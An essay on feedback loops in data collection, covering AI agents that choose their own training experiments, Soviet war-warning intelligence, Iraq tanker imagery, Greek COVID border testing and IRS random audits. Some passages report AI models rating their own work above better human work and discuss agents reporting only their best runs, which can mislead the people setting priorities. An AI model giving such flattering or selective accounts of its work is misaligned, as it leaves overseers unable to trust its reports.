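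A model trained on such records learns a lot about a small range of reactions and very little about the rest. Jia and colleagues trained some models to predict reaction success using reactions that people had chosen, and others using the random experiments. The models trained on random experiments did better, even though they had fewer examples.

This is strong evidence that chemists' choices were narrower than the chemistry required, and that the resulting data made models worse. The study covers only one family of crystals, though, so random choices might do worse where successful reactions are much rarer. It also documents only part of a collection loop, because the chemists' recorded habits did not come from a model's advice, and the study did not follow chemists who used a biased model to plan their next reactions.

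### AI tools and the range of research topics

If researchers in many fields turn to topics for which data already exist, the narrowing might be visible in science as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 41.3 million natural science papers, using a language model to identify the ones whose authors had used AI. Checked against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

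Scientists who used AI did better individually than those who did not. They published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues gave each paper a position in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. Research that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than other research and led to 22% less engagement between scientists. The researchers concluded that research using AI was moving towards areas with the most data, and that AI was automating established fields more than opening new ones.

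The study's design can't show that AI caused either effect, because nobody randomly assigned scientists to use AI. The gap in papers and citations is too large to assume that a tool produced all of it. Scientists in large, well-funded laboratories may publish more and also adopt new tools sooner, which could account for much of the gap.

The narrowing could also have another explanation. Suppose scientists in a field work on ten topics, and only four have enough data for machine learning. Some of the people working on those four start to use AI, and nobody changes topic. AI papers will then cover four topics while other papers cover all ten, yet the field will be no narrower than before. To show that AI narrows research, someone would have to track what scientists study before and after they gain access to it, and compare them with similar scientists who don't gain access.

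A causal effect is still plausible. In the mountain game described earlier, revealing a fairly good option reduced exploration, and Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in genetic research. A large dataset could attract scientists in the same way. But the publication records don't show how often scientists let AI choose their topic rather than only using it to analyse data.

### AI agents that choose experiments and training data

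AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, now make some of these choices themselves. The clearest records come from AI development, where an experiment often means training a model on a new mixture of data. In *Piccolo*, Ling, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used agents to develop a family of models that answer multiple-choice questions about text and images. The project made 647 training attempts for the largest model alone.

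The agents proposed a change, ran the experiment, checked for gains and losses in each subject, and stored the findings in a shared memory that they consulted before the next proposal. People set priorities and budgets, suggested new methods and reviewed major changes. Their preferences and the agents' accumulated findings determined which experiments came next. The process is therefore a complete collection loop, in which findings influence both people's priorities and the next training dataset.

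It can also detect mistakes. In one round, the model's score on arts questions fell from 55.19 to 52.66. The agents traced the loss to the training data, where only 3.1% of questions concerned the arts. They returned to the earlier model and tested two new mixtures of training data. The model trained with more arts material scored 0.70 points higher on arts than the one trained with only general knowledge added, though it did not recover all of the loss. The agents could detect the problem because the test questions covered the arts whether or not the training data did.

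In another experiment, the agents used test results to decide which 10% of an early training mixture to replace. This gave a score of 56.56, compared with 54.45 with random replacements. The result is compatible with Jia and colleagues' finding that random data were better than data chosen by people, because the chemists had kept returning to popular reactions, while the agents looked for subjects in which the model was doing badly. Searching for failures is much less likely to produce self-confirming data than repeating successes.

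Even so, agents can't detect that a model has become worse at a skill if none of their test questions covers it. They may also choose changes that suit the particular questions used to guide them. To check for this in their study of data mixtures, Ling and colleagues used about 4,000 questions to guide decisions and kept another 2,000 to confirm the results. The largest model also ranked first on the private part of an outside benchmark, so its performance did not depend entirely on the project's own tests.

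### When a model grades the record it learns from

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, went further and trained a model to conduct training experiments. They collected 350 records of agents improving other models, each covering the whole process from planning to final result. They kept a record only if the agent had closed more than half the gap between a "base" model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and a standard version that has. For instance, if the base model scored 20 and the standard version 60, the agent's model had to score above 40.

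A language model called GLM-5.3 then judged the agents' individual decisions, such as which data to use. It judged each decision three times, and the majority verdict was used. Finally, the researchers trained GLM-5.3 itself on the messages whose decisions had passed, about 76% of the total. GLM-5.3 thus helped choose its own training data, so if it had wrongly approved of some habit, the training could have reinforced that habit.

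The researchers had people audit 400 of the decisions, with two reviewers for each and a third to settle disagreements. The reviewers accepted 97.5% of GLM-5.3's quality judgments, but they saw each judgment and its reasons before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree. They could also have missed any problems that GLM-5.3 missed.

A better measure is whether the trained model does better work. Zheng and colleagues used PostTrainBench, a benchmark of six tests. For each test, an agent gets a fresh copy of a small language model and has ten hours to train it to do well. GLM-5.3's overall score rose from 36.56 to 45.61 after it learned from the complete records, and to 48.24 after it learned only from the approved messages. The training data overlapped with one of the six tests, but that test accounts for only about half a point of the nearly 12-point gain.

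This is good evidence that GLM-5.3's judgments did not trap it in its own mistakes, at least after one round of training. The 2.63-point advantage of selecting messages is less certain than the overall gain, because chance can affect scores a lot in these experiments. In three runs of the original model, the score on the writing test ranged from 26 to 53.

Keeping only successful records may also teach a model to choose a dataset simply because it is popular. If nearly every agent starts with the same dataset, it will appear in nearly every success, and few records will show what would have happened with a different one. The records include mistakes that agents made before succeeding, but they leave out projects that never reached the threshold. Zheng and colleagues cite another study in which agents repaired their code and repeated their training runs but rarely revised their initial strategies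 in response to feedback.

Epoch AI (November 2026) reported similar behaviour in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had difficulty identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better human work, which is a reason for caution when a model grades experiments by similar models.

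These habits could mislead the people who set priorities, even if every reported result is accurate. Suppose that two data strategies, A and B, are equally good, and that the scores of individual training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. An agent comes up with A first, so it runs nine experiments with A and one with B. On average, the best of the nine will score about 1.5 points above the single run with B. If the agent reports the best result for each strategy, its manager will seem to have a reason to put more money into A.

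Testing the winning model on new questions can show whether it is really good, but not whether B would have produced an equally good one in nine attempts. The manager would also need to know how many attempts each strategy had and its average result.

Neither Piccolo nor RSI-Prime documents a self-confirming result of this kind, and Epoch AI tested models on individual tasks without following a research programme through many rounds. The concern about AI research agents is therefore inferred from their habits and from how the projects select data. To test it, researchers could restart a project from an early stage and give the strategies the agents dropped as many attempts as the ones they pursued. Piccolo's archive would help, because the team kept its unsuccessful runs.

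## Intelligence tasking: Soviet war warning, Iraq in 2002 and AI today

Unlike an AI research team, which can go back and give a neglected strategy more attempts, an intelligence service can't photograph a depot on a day that has already passed, and it may never learn what a rival government was planning. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had both a computer model that scored the danger of nuclear attack and a worldwide campaign to collect signs of an attack. In 2002, US analysts studying Iraq had no such model, but they may have mistaken a change in their own collection for a change in Iraqi behaviour.

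### A computer score for the danger of attack

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, developed VRYAN, a computer model of the balance of power with the United States. The name was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) gives a detailed account. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote it after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

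KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they tried to measure superiority. The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

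The software reduced all this to one number for Soviet power, on a scale that fixed American power at 100.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

The KGB reportedly sent results monthly to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The declassified report also contains a claim, whose source is blacked out, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks.

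The score measured relative strength as the KGB chose to weight it, not the probability of an attack. If the American economy grew and nothing else changed, the Soviet score would fall and the danger of war would appear to rise. More economic data could make the comparison more accurate, but couldn't test the premise that a stronger United States would attack.

The Advisory Board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. It found no evidence that Soviet leaders had based contingency plans on the score, and the model apparently had no connection to military operational plans. The Board suspected that a scientific-looking number would have appealed to these leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, but this was a guess.

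### What the KGB told its officers to look for

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered a campaign to collect warning signs. Historians usually call the campaign RYaN, but American reviewers used "VRYAN" for both the campaign and the computer model, so the two are easy to confuse.

The model's output may have helped to prompt the campaign, but this is unproven. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, reports that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to produce an estimate of world trends, which indicated that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. The order to collect warning signs followed within months. But Fischer considered the order's origins unclear and suggested other causes. In February 1981, American aircraft had begun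 flying towards Soviet airspace and turning back at the last minute. Soviet leaders also remembered Hitler's surprise attack in 1941.

KGB offices abroad received their first instructions in November 1981. Some officers thought that headquarters had written them too hastily. According to the Advisory Board, the instructions included watching money and gold flows on Wall Street and the movement of rare paintings. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses East German files that describe many other indicators, such as activity in the White House parking lot. By 1986 the catalogue had grown to 292 indicators. East Germany's foreign intelligence service reported that it could cover 226 of them, or 77%, to varying degrees.

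Some indicators were sensible. For example, the catalogue mentioned two presidential aircraft equipped to operate during a nuclear war, and unusual activity around them would have been worth knowing about. But many signs could easily have had innocent explanations, and a long list of such signs will produce alarms even in peacetime.

Suppose each indicator has a 2% chance of appearing in an ordinary month. A service that watches 113 indicators will see about two a month, and a service that watches 226 will see four or five. Watching twice as many indicators doubles the monthly count, even if nothing has changed in Washington. To interpret the count, analysts would need to know how often each indicator had appeared in the past and how much weight to give it.

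In his comments on the files that Schaefer and colleagues published, Fischer wrote that the KGB and the East Germans did not appear to have ranked the indicators or weighted them numerically. He could not tell whether a certain number of signs would have led them to predict an attack. The possibility of a false alarm received only a passing mention.

The services also had a way to dismiss reassuring evidence. Their agents inside NATO headquarters had learned in detail about its "crisis management" system, which was designed to warn of an attack from the East. The KGB and the East Germans decided that NATO could also use the system to prepare its own attack, so a document showing that NATO was planning for defence could do little to reduce their suspicions.

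### Reports that their authors did not believe

The best-known account of how the campaign worked comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He said headquarters required officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it, then became alarmed by the reports and demanded more. Gordievsky called this "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment", a phrase that Schaefer and colleagues quote and debate.

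The Advisory Board describes the same problem in the KGB's London office. None of the political officers who concentrated on the campaign believed an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the office might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Gordievsky was one of the Board's sources, so this may not be independent confirmation.

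If the account is right, the London reports were worse than the self-confirming data in the satellite example, because dividing by search effort can correct for extra photographs, but no calculation can correct a report written to please headquarters. In February 1983, Moscow began to require a report every two weeks, whether or not officers had anything new. This could have produced a record of searches that found nothing, which most collection loops lack, but only if officers felt free to say that they had found nothing.

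It is less clear whether these reports ever reached the computer model. The Advisory Board's description of the model's data mentions the KGB's data-entry staff, outside experts and economic statistics, but not reports from officers abroad. A 1988 US intelligence estimate described VRYAN as part of an effort to collect data and analyse it by computer, which suggests that the Soviets at least intended to connect the two. The East German files also mention plans to process the warning indicators by computer, but according to Fischer's comments on the files, problems with software and algorithms were apparently never resolved.

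There is therefore no good evidence that reports from the field changed the VRYAN score, but they could have influenced Soviet leaders without doing so. Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who wrote that information from the campaign went into daily briefing books for the Politburo. The best-supported part of the loop, from anxious leaders to officers in the field and back, didn't need a computer.

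### How seriously Moscow took the warnings

Some historians doubt that even this loop had much effect. The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said the KGB feared it might be cover for a real attack, and many later writers concluded that the exercise nearly caused a nuclear war.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that the near-war is a myth. In October 1983, a month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about RYaN were still to come. Officials did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986, and until early 1985 they usually called RYaN a "problem" rather than an operation. Miles also found that the case for a near-war rested largely on four versions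 of Gordievsky's recollections. Soviet-bloc observers had watched similar exercises in earlier years and understood what they were.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a computerised warning system almost started a war in 1983, but weaker evidence against Gordievsky's claim that officers sent reports they didn't believe. Headquarters could demand reports, and officers could exaggerate them, long before anyone had agreed on a final list of indicators or written working software. The KGB's archives, which might settle the matter, have never been generally open to scholars.

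Fischer also became more cautious. In 1997 he concluded that the war scare was real, but in his later comments for *Forecasting Nuclear War*, he counted himself among the commentators who had been "mesmerized" by the stark tone of Gordievsky's material. He pointed to a private conversation in 1981 in which Andropov said the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Fischer still thought Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid, even if they exaggerated the threat.

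He also quoted Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, who dismissed RYaN as "window dressing". Bakatin said it amounted to regular reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. If most reports were like that, the campaign should have calmed Moscow. The monthly summaries from 1986 to 1989 do seem fairly calm. For example, they described NATO's nuclear consultations in Able Archer 87 as part of an exercise. But those summaries date from a friendlier period, and no RYaN summary from November 1983 is available. Officers may have exaggerated the danger in 1983 and reported more soberly a few years later.

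### False alarms and missed warnings

A false warning of nuclear attack could cause the war it predicts. Soviet military writings held that the side that struck first would have an overwhelming advantage, and Soviet exercises regularly included a strike on NATO just before NATO could launch its own. The Advisory Board warned that a misperception could easily lead to a strong reaction under this doctrine. The Soviets also calculated that new American missiles in Europe would cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. That would leave almost no time to collect more evidence.

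A missed warning could be just as catastrophic. The United States estimated that after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. Soviet leaders therefore had reason to want a system that missed nothing, but a more sensitive system raises more false alarms.

Because attacks are rare, nearly all of a warning system's alarms could be false even if the system were very accurate. Suppose an enemy prepares to attack in one month out of 10,000, and the system detects 99% of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary months. Over 10,000 months, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm has about a 1% chance of being true. Experience won't do much to correct the system either, because when a month passes without an attack, someone who believes in the danger can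 conclude that the enemy has postponed it.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signalled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, which largely supports Miles, suggests that this incident may reveal more about nuclear stability than Able Archer does. The details remain controversial, but the Soviets may have hesitated to trust their warning system because they thought an attack unlikely for political reasons. They had formed that belief separately from the system, so it could have protected them from the system's mistake. If years of alarmist reports had convinced them that an attack was coming, they would have found the same signal harder to dismiss.

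The United States may have made the opposite error. In two 1984 estimates, its intelligence agencies said that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and the agencies treated statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Advisory Board thought the agencies had explained away evidence that didn't fit. It also found that later assessments disagreed, but nobody issued comprehensive collection requirements that might have resolved the question. The Board quoted an earlier review warning that judgments formed early in a situation had "narrowed collection requirements". If Miles is right, the 1984 estimates were closer to the truth than the Board believed, but the agencies still lacked the evidence to be so confident.

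The Board recommended that analysts estimate both the probability of each explanation and the damage that wrongly rejecting it would do. Suppose they think there is only a 10% chance that Soviet fears are real. Ignoring real fears would do 100 units of damage, and making an exercise less provocative would do one unit. The expected damage from ignoring the fears is 10 units, so the precaution is worth taking even though the fears are probably not real. The same reasoning gives much less support to a pre-emptive strike, because a strike makes a catastrophe certain to prevent one that is only possible.

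### Tanker trucks in Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had resumed production of chemical weapons. They were wrong. *Case Study*, the presidential commission's report of 2005, traced the mistake largely to satellite photographs of a distinctive tanker truck. Iraq had regularly used this "Samarra-type" truck in shipments of chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts reasoned as follows:

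1. The trucks at suspect sites were a sign of chemical weapons.
2. The number of shipments meant that the Iraqi army already had such weapons in its supply system.
3. Iraq must therefore have added to its stockpile and restarted production within the past year.

The commission criticised analysts for building one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, if each of three such judgments has an 80% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%.

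The apparent rise in shipments was also doubtful. Until 2000, satellites photographed Iraq mainly to support the aircraft patrolling its no-fly zones. In 2001 and 2002, after recommendations to pay more attention to Iraqi weapons, the United States more than doubled the imagery it collected on them. It expanded coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites in March 2002, the same month that analysts began to see an "increase" in truck activity. Not all of the analysts knew that the collection had changed.

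The commission distinguished between sites that satellites had photographed regularly before March and sites that they hadn't. Analysts could compare activity before and after March only at the first kind. The Al Musayyib Barracks, which was central to the analysts' conclusions, had not been photographed regularly before March because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons. An analyst who didn't know this could easily have concluded that trucks which had been there all winter had just arrived.

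The commission wrote that the rise "may have been due, at least in part", to the greater volume of imagery, but it did not estimate how large that part was. It also gave other reasons for the mistaken judgment. Human sources provided little information, much of it unreliable, so analysts relied more heavily on the photographs than they should have.

Correcting for search effort would not have been enough, because analysts had also misread what the trucks were for. After the war, the US agency responsible for satellite imagery re-examined the pictures of Al Musayyib using information from inspections and interviews with former commanders. It concluded that the pictures showed ordinary maintenance and logistics. The commission suggested that analysts should have considered whether the trucks carried water or were there to fight fires. Dividing sightings by the number of photographs could have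 undermined the claim that Iraq had recently restarted production, by showing that the trucks were no more common than before, but it couldn't have shown what they carried.

Suspicion of Iraq led to more photographs, which produced more sightings, which strengthened the suspicion. No AI was involved, but this is a well-documented example of people treating the results of their own increased attention as new evidence about the world. The evidence covers only one turn of the cycle, because the commission did not report that the new sightings led collectors to order still more photographs of the same sites.

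A similar error can occur in the reports that leaders read. The commission noted that frequent items on one subject in the president's daily briefing seemed to confirm one another, even when they all came from the same source. In that case, repeated reporting rather than extra collection makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### From what analysts read to what a service collects

Paul Pillar, a former senior US intelligence officer, argued in 2006 that political pressure had distorted the search for evidence on Iraq. In a passage that Stray quotes, he compared intelligence work to a field with more rocks than anyone can turn over. Officers normally choose rocks using past patterns and their own judgment. If policymakers keep asking about certain rocks, the agencies concentrate on those. The many reports that result make whatever lies under those rocks seem a bigger part of the problem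 than it is.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the agencies' assessments, and blamed poor collection and analysis. Pillar's argument could still be right, because analysts could assess every report honestly and still get a distorted picture from the choice of which reports to seek. It is hard to tell whether that happened. Policymakers may ask repeatedly about a danger because it is serious, and the commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq given its history.

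In Stray's account of AI in intelligence, a recommender system takes the policymaker's role. The research had support from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which had challenged researchers to automate a daily report tailored to each intelligence worker. The software must select the reports that matter to each analyst, often without a search query. Most commercial recommenders learn what matters from clicks, ratings and other signs of engagement.

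This can create a fast loop within the reports a service already has. An analyst clicks on reports about site A, and the system recommends more of them. If the system also treats one analyst's clicks as a sign of quality when it recommends reports to others, a whole group may end up reading about A. The slower loop, through collection, begins when those analysts ask for new reports on A.

The second loop could matter more. For example, a service might at first collect 30 reports a month, 15 on each of two equally important sites, A and B. Because of an analyst's past clicks, the recommender doubles the ratio of A reports to B reports that the analyst reads. The analyst then divides the next month's collection between the sites in that same ratio.

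| Month | Reports collected on A and B | A's share of the analyst's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 and 15 | 67% |
| 2 | 20 and 10 | 80% |
| 3 | 24 and 6 | 89% |
| 4 | 27 and 3 | 94% |

If the analyst had no influence over collection, A's share would stay at 67% and the service would get 15 new reports a month on B. With both loops, reports on B nearly disappear by the fourth month, so even a balanced recommender would have little on B to show.

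These numbers are invented, and real analysts would not follow their reading so mechanically. Stray supports the argument with simulations in which commercial recommenders narrow what people see. Those simulations typically assume that people come to prefer whatever they have already seen, but there is little evidence that recommenders cause such changes on real platforms. Unlike someone choosing a film, intelligence analysts are also told to consider contrary information. But researchers have found confirmation bias in intelligence tasks, and an analyst who doesn't notice a bias is unlikely to adjust the software to correct it.

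As a remedy, Stray proposes having people rate the quality of what the system selects, instead of relying on clicks. For collection, the article draws on the CIA analyst Richards Heuer's advice to look for evidence that could disprove a hypothesis. An intelligence service that followed this advice would use some of its satellites to look for signs that site A was harmless.

### AI and tasking now

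Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, list four roles for AI in intelligence: collection support, automated analysis, evaluation support and deciding which information deserves an analyst's attention. They examined the last of these mathematically and found that the value of such a system depends on how people use it as well as on its own properties. A test of how accurately a recommender ranks old reports therefore can't show what will happen when analysts use its rankings to request new ones.

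It is less clear which systems influence tasking in practice. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says AI has cut some processing of satellite images and intercepted signals from hours to minutes and can draft assessments in seconds. But it also says tasking decisions are still "episodic" and different data sources are largely combined by hand. The article names no AI system that now chooses targets for satellites or agents, and gives no example of a collection loop. Because intelligence services keep their methods secret, the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that no such loop exists.

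Outside intelligence work, the US Border Patrol's licence plate programme is a documented case of an algorithm influencing collection decisions, though not of a complete feedback loop.

AI can also influence tasking without being connected to a tasking system. An analyst might ask a chatbot to suggest explanations for activity at a site, then order photographs to test the first one. If the chatbot leaves out a plausible explanation, such as water trucks, the analyst may never request the evidence that would support it. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, people asked more one-sided questions when a chatbot agreed with them. It is an open question whether professional analysts would also order more one-sided collection.

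The Cipher Brief article proposes that services replace periodic tasking with "dynamic prioritization", in which collection and analysis continually influence each other. It cites counterterrorism operations, where analysis informed action in near real time and the results quickly changed what the services collected next. Stray expected the loop through collection to be slow, but this change would speed it up. In the example of sites A and B, a service that revised its collection every day would reach the fourth row of the table in four days instead of four months.

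Faster tasking would also let analysts drop a mistaken suspicion of site A sooner, but it would not help them discover that they were wrong to think site B was quiet.

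## Keeping part of the collection random: border tests and tax audits

An analyst who wrongly believes that site B is quiet will discover the mistake only if someone photographs it anyway. Such exploration leaves fewer photographs for site A. Two governments have explored in this way on a national scale. In 2020 Greece used some of its scarce COVID-19 tests on travellers from places it knew little about. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited random samples of tax returns since tax year 2001. Both also looked hardest where they expected to find the most, so they had to correct their counts for uneven search effort.

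### Weighting by the chance of collection

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 20 infected people. A health agency tests 900 people in the first group and 100 in the second, choosing at random within each group. On average it finds 18 infections in the first group and 2 in the second, which makes infection look nine times as common in the first. But everyone in the first group had a 90% chance of a test, and everyone in the second had a 10% chance. Dividing each count by that chance gives

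18 / 0.9 = 20 and 2 / 0.1 = 20

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is a case's chance of entering the data. Each infection found in the second group counts as ten, to include the nine that nobody found. The correction to the urn model of policing uses the same idea.

The estimate of 20 is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off if the agency tested few people.

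| People tested, out of 1,000 | Infections found, on average | Standard error of the estimate | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 18 | 1.5 | Almost 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 13 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 44 | 82% |
| 0 | 0 | No estimate | 100% |

With 100 tests, each additional infection found raises the estimate by 10. With 10 tests, the agency usually finds no infections and estimates zero, but if it finds any, it estimates at least 100. With no tests, the group could contain anywhere from 0 to 1,000 infections, and no weighting can narrow that range.

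The method also requires the agency to know each person's chance of being tested. If nurses pick the 100 people who look most ill and find 12 infections, dividing by 0.1 gives 120, six times the true number. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gets exact answers only by assuming that the recorded facts fully explain who is observed and that every kind of case has some minimum chance of being observed. Researchers using old records have to hope that both assumptions hold, but an agency can make them true by choosing people at random, with chances it sets itself.

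### How Greece divided its border tests

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one in six arrivals. From early August until the end of October, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they designed it and what it found. Reinforcement learning is a method in which software learns from the results of its own choices. Eva worked as follows:

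1. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region and its members' ages and genders.
2. Eva sorted travellers into types and estimated how many of each type were infected, using about two weeks of test results. In practice it formed the types from country and region alone.
3. It decided how many travellers of each type to test at each point of entry.
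4. Laboratories returned the results within 48 hours, and Eva updated its estimates.

Only about two travellers in 1,000 tested positive, so a few tests weren't enough to estimate the infection rate for a type of traveller reliably. If none of 50 travellers from a region tests positive, the true rate there could still be as high as 6%. Eva therefore combined each type's results with those from other types, a technique called empirical Bayes. For example, suppose the results from other types are given the same weight as one infection in 500 tests. If a new type has no infections in 50 tests, its estimate is 1 in 550, or 0.18%. If it has three, the estimate is 4 in 550, or 0.73%, whereas its own results alone would give 6%.

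Eva then gave each type a score that increased with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. A type with an estimate of 0.2% from 50 tests could therefore outrank one with 0.3% from 5,000, because its true rate might be much higher. Testing more of these travellers reduced the uncertainty and therefore the score, unless the tests found infections. Eva also allowed for tests whose results were still pending, so that it didn't keep selecting the same type.

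Eva discarded results more than 16 days old because infection rates changed so quickly. If it had tested only the types of traveler with the highest estimates, within days it would have had no recent results for many of the others. Its designers warned that infections in one of those types could then have risen sharply without Eva detecting it, so it had to keep testing them too.

Bastani and colleagues compared Eva with four other ways of using the same number of tests.

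| How else Greece might have chosen travellers | Infections found for every 100 that Eva found, August and September | Same, October |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54 | 73 |
| By the home country's cases per person | 69 | 92 |
| By its deaths per person | 73 | 89 |
| By its share of positive tests | 80 | 87 |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have found, and in October it found 1.36 times as many. Its advantage shrank because fewer people travelled in October, so Greece could test 31% of arrivals instead of 18%, and the choice of whom to test matters less when a larger share is tested.

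Greece never ran the four alternatives, so the researchers estimated their results with inverse propensity weighting. Suppose 1,000 travellers of each of two types arrive. Eva tests 400 of the first type and finds 12 infections, and tests 100 of the second and finds one. Weighting gives estimates of 30 infections among the first type and 10 among the second. Testing 500 of the 2,000 travellers at random would have found about a quarter of the 40 infections, or 10, compared with Eva's 13. This calculation works only because Eva tested some travellers of both types.

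The figures come from Eva's own designers, and the estimate for random testing has a margin of about 9 points in the peak season. The comparison also combines the effects of targeting and exploration. To measure what exploration added, the researchers would have to compare Eva with a version that always tested the types with the highest estimates.

Other evidence suggests that the tests gave Greece information it could not have found elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues trained models on countries' published cases, deaths and testing figures to predict whether Eva would estimate that more than 0.5% of a country's travellers were infected. The models' AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52, about as good as guessing. Adding the country's identity as an input raised it only to 0.62. Eva's estimates were not perfect either, but a government that relied on the published figures would have had little idea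 which travellers were infected.

Exploration was hard to justify to officials. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, the designers explain that they chose simple methods so that non-technical decision-makers could follow the reasoning. They showed officials the range of plausible infection rates for each type, which made clear why a type with a moderate estimate might need more tests. The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* found that only a few of the studies it covered had solved large-scale problems in practice, and Eva was one of them.

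### What random tax audits find

Most tax audits target returns that look wrong. These audits can't show how much tax goes unpaid on returns that look fine, so the IRS also runs the National Research Program, which audits a random sample. Returns are chosen at random within groups, and some groups are sampled at higher rates. The first study covered about 46,000 returns and oversampled high-income ones, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. To estimate a national total, analysts have to weight each return according to its chance of selection, as in the infection example.

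GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, summarises the programme's findings. In 2014 and 2015, about 65% of people with income from their own unincorporated business understated it, by an average of $13,500. Another 28% reported it correctly, and 7.5% overstated it. People misreported about 55% of income when little or no independent record of it reached the IRS, but only 1% when an employer or other third party reported most of it.

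The random audits also showed that looking for rich people by their reported income would miss those who had hidden it. Of the 1.9 million taxpayers who reported a loss or no income, about 37% turned out to belong in a higher income category, sometimes a much higher one.

Random selection doesn't help if the auditor misses the evasion. The IRS compares what different auditors find on similar returns, then estimates what the best auditor would have found on all of them. For 2014 to 2016, this raised its estimate of annual tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. The adjustment can be too low if every auditor misses some schemes, or too high if the "best" auditor sees evasion that isn't there. When the IRS had specialists in very wealthy taxpayers look at returns with more than $30 million of income, they generally flagged different problems than the programme's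 usual auditors had.

Researchers have also used the random audits to study whether the targeted ones are fair. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it selected returns without knowing anyone's race. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers. The researchers then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. Looking for the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Looking for wrongly claimed credits, or trying to avoid audits that found nothing, tended to increase the disparity. This comparison needed random audits because targeted audits include few of the returns that a different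 rule would have chosen.

### Combining targeting with estimation

Random audits bring in less money than targeted ones. Suppose the IRS can audit 1,000 of 100,000 returns. A model gives high scores to 5,000 returns, which have an average of $10,000 each in unpaid tax. The other 95,000 have an average of $500. If the IRS audits only high-scoring returns, it finds $10 million. If it audits 800 high-scoring returns and 200 randomly chosen low-scoring ones, it finds $8.1 million.

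For that $1.9 million, the IRS learns about a group that owes $47.5 million in total, nearly as much as the $50 million owed by the high-scoring group. The estimate would be rough. If the amount owed varies among low-scoring returns with a standard deviation of $2,000, 200 audits give a standard error of about $13 million. Without those audits, the IRS would have no current measurement of almost half the unpaid tax, and its next model would be trained only on returns the last one had flagged.

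In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) looked for a better compromise by treating each year's audits as a single batch that must both find unpaid tax and accurately estimate it for all taxpayers. On real IRS data, their method gave an unbiased estimate while finding about as much tax as comparable approaches. Several of the researchers worked at the IRS, and the team said the agency was incorporating this and related research into how it selects audits.

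The IRS has since redesigned the National Research Program along similar lines. For the tax year 2019, it began using AI models to predict how likely each return was to be wrong and by how much. It then drew two samples:

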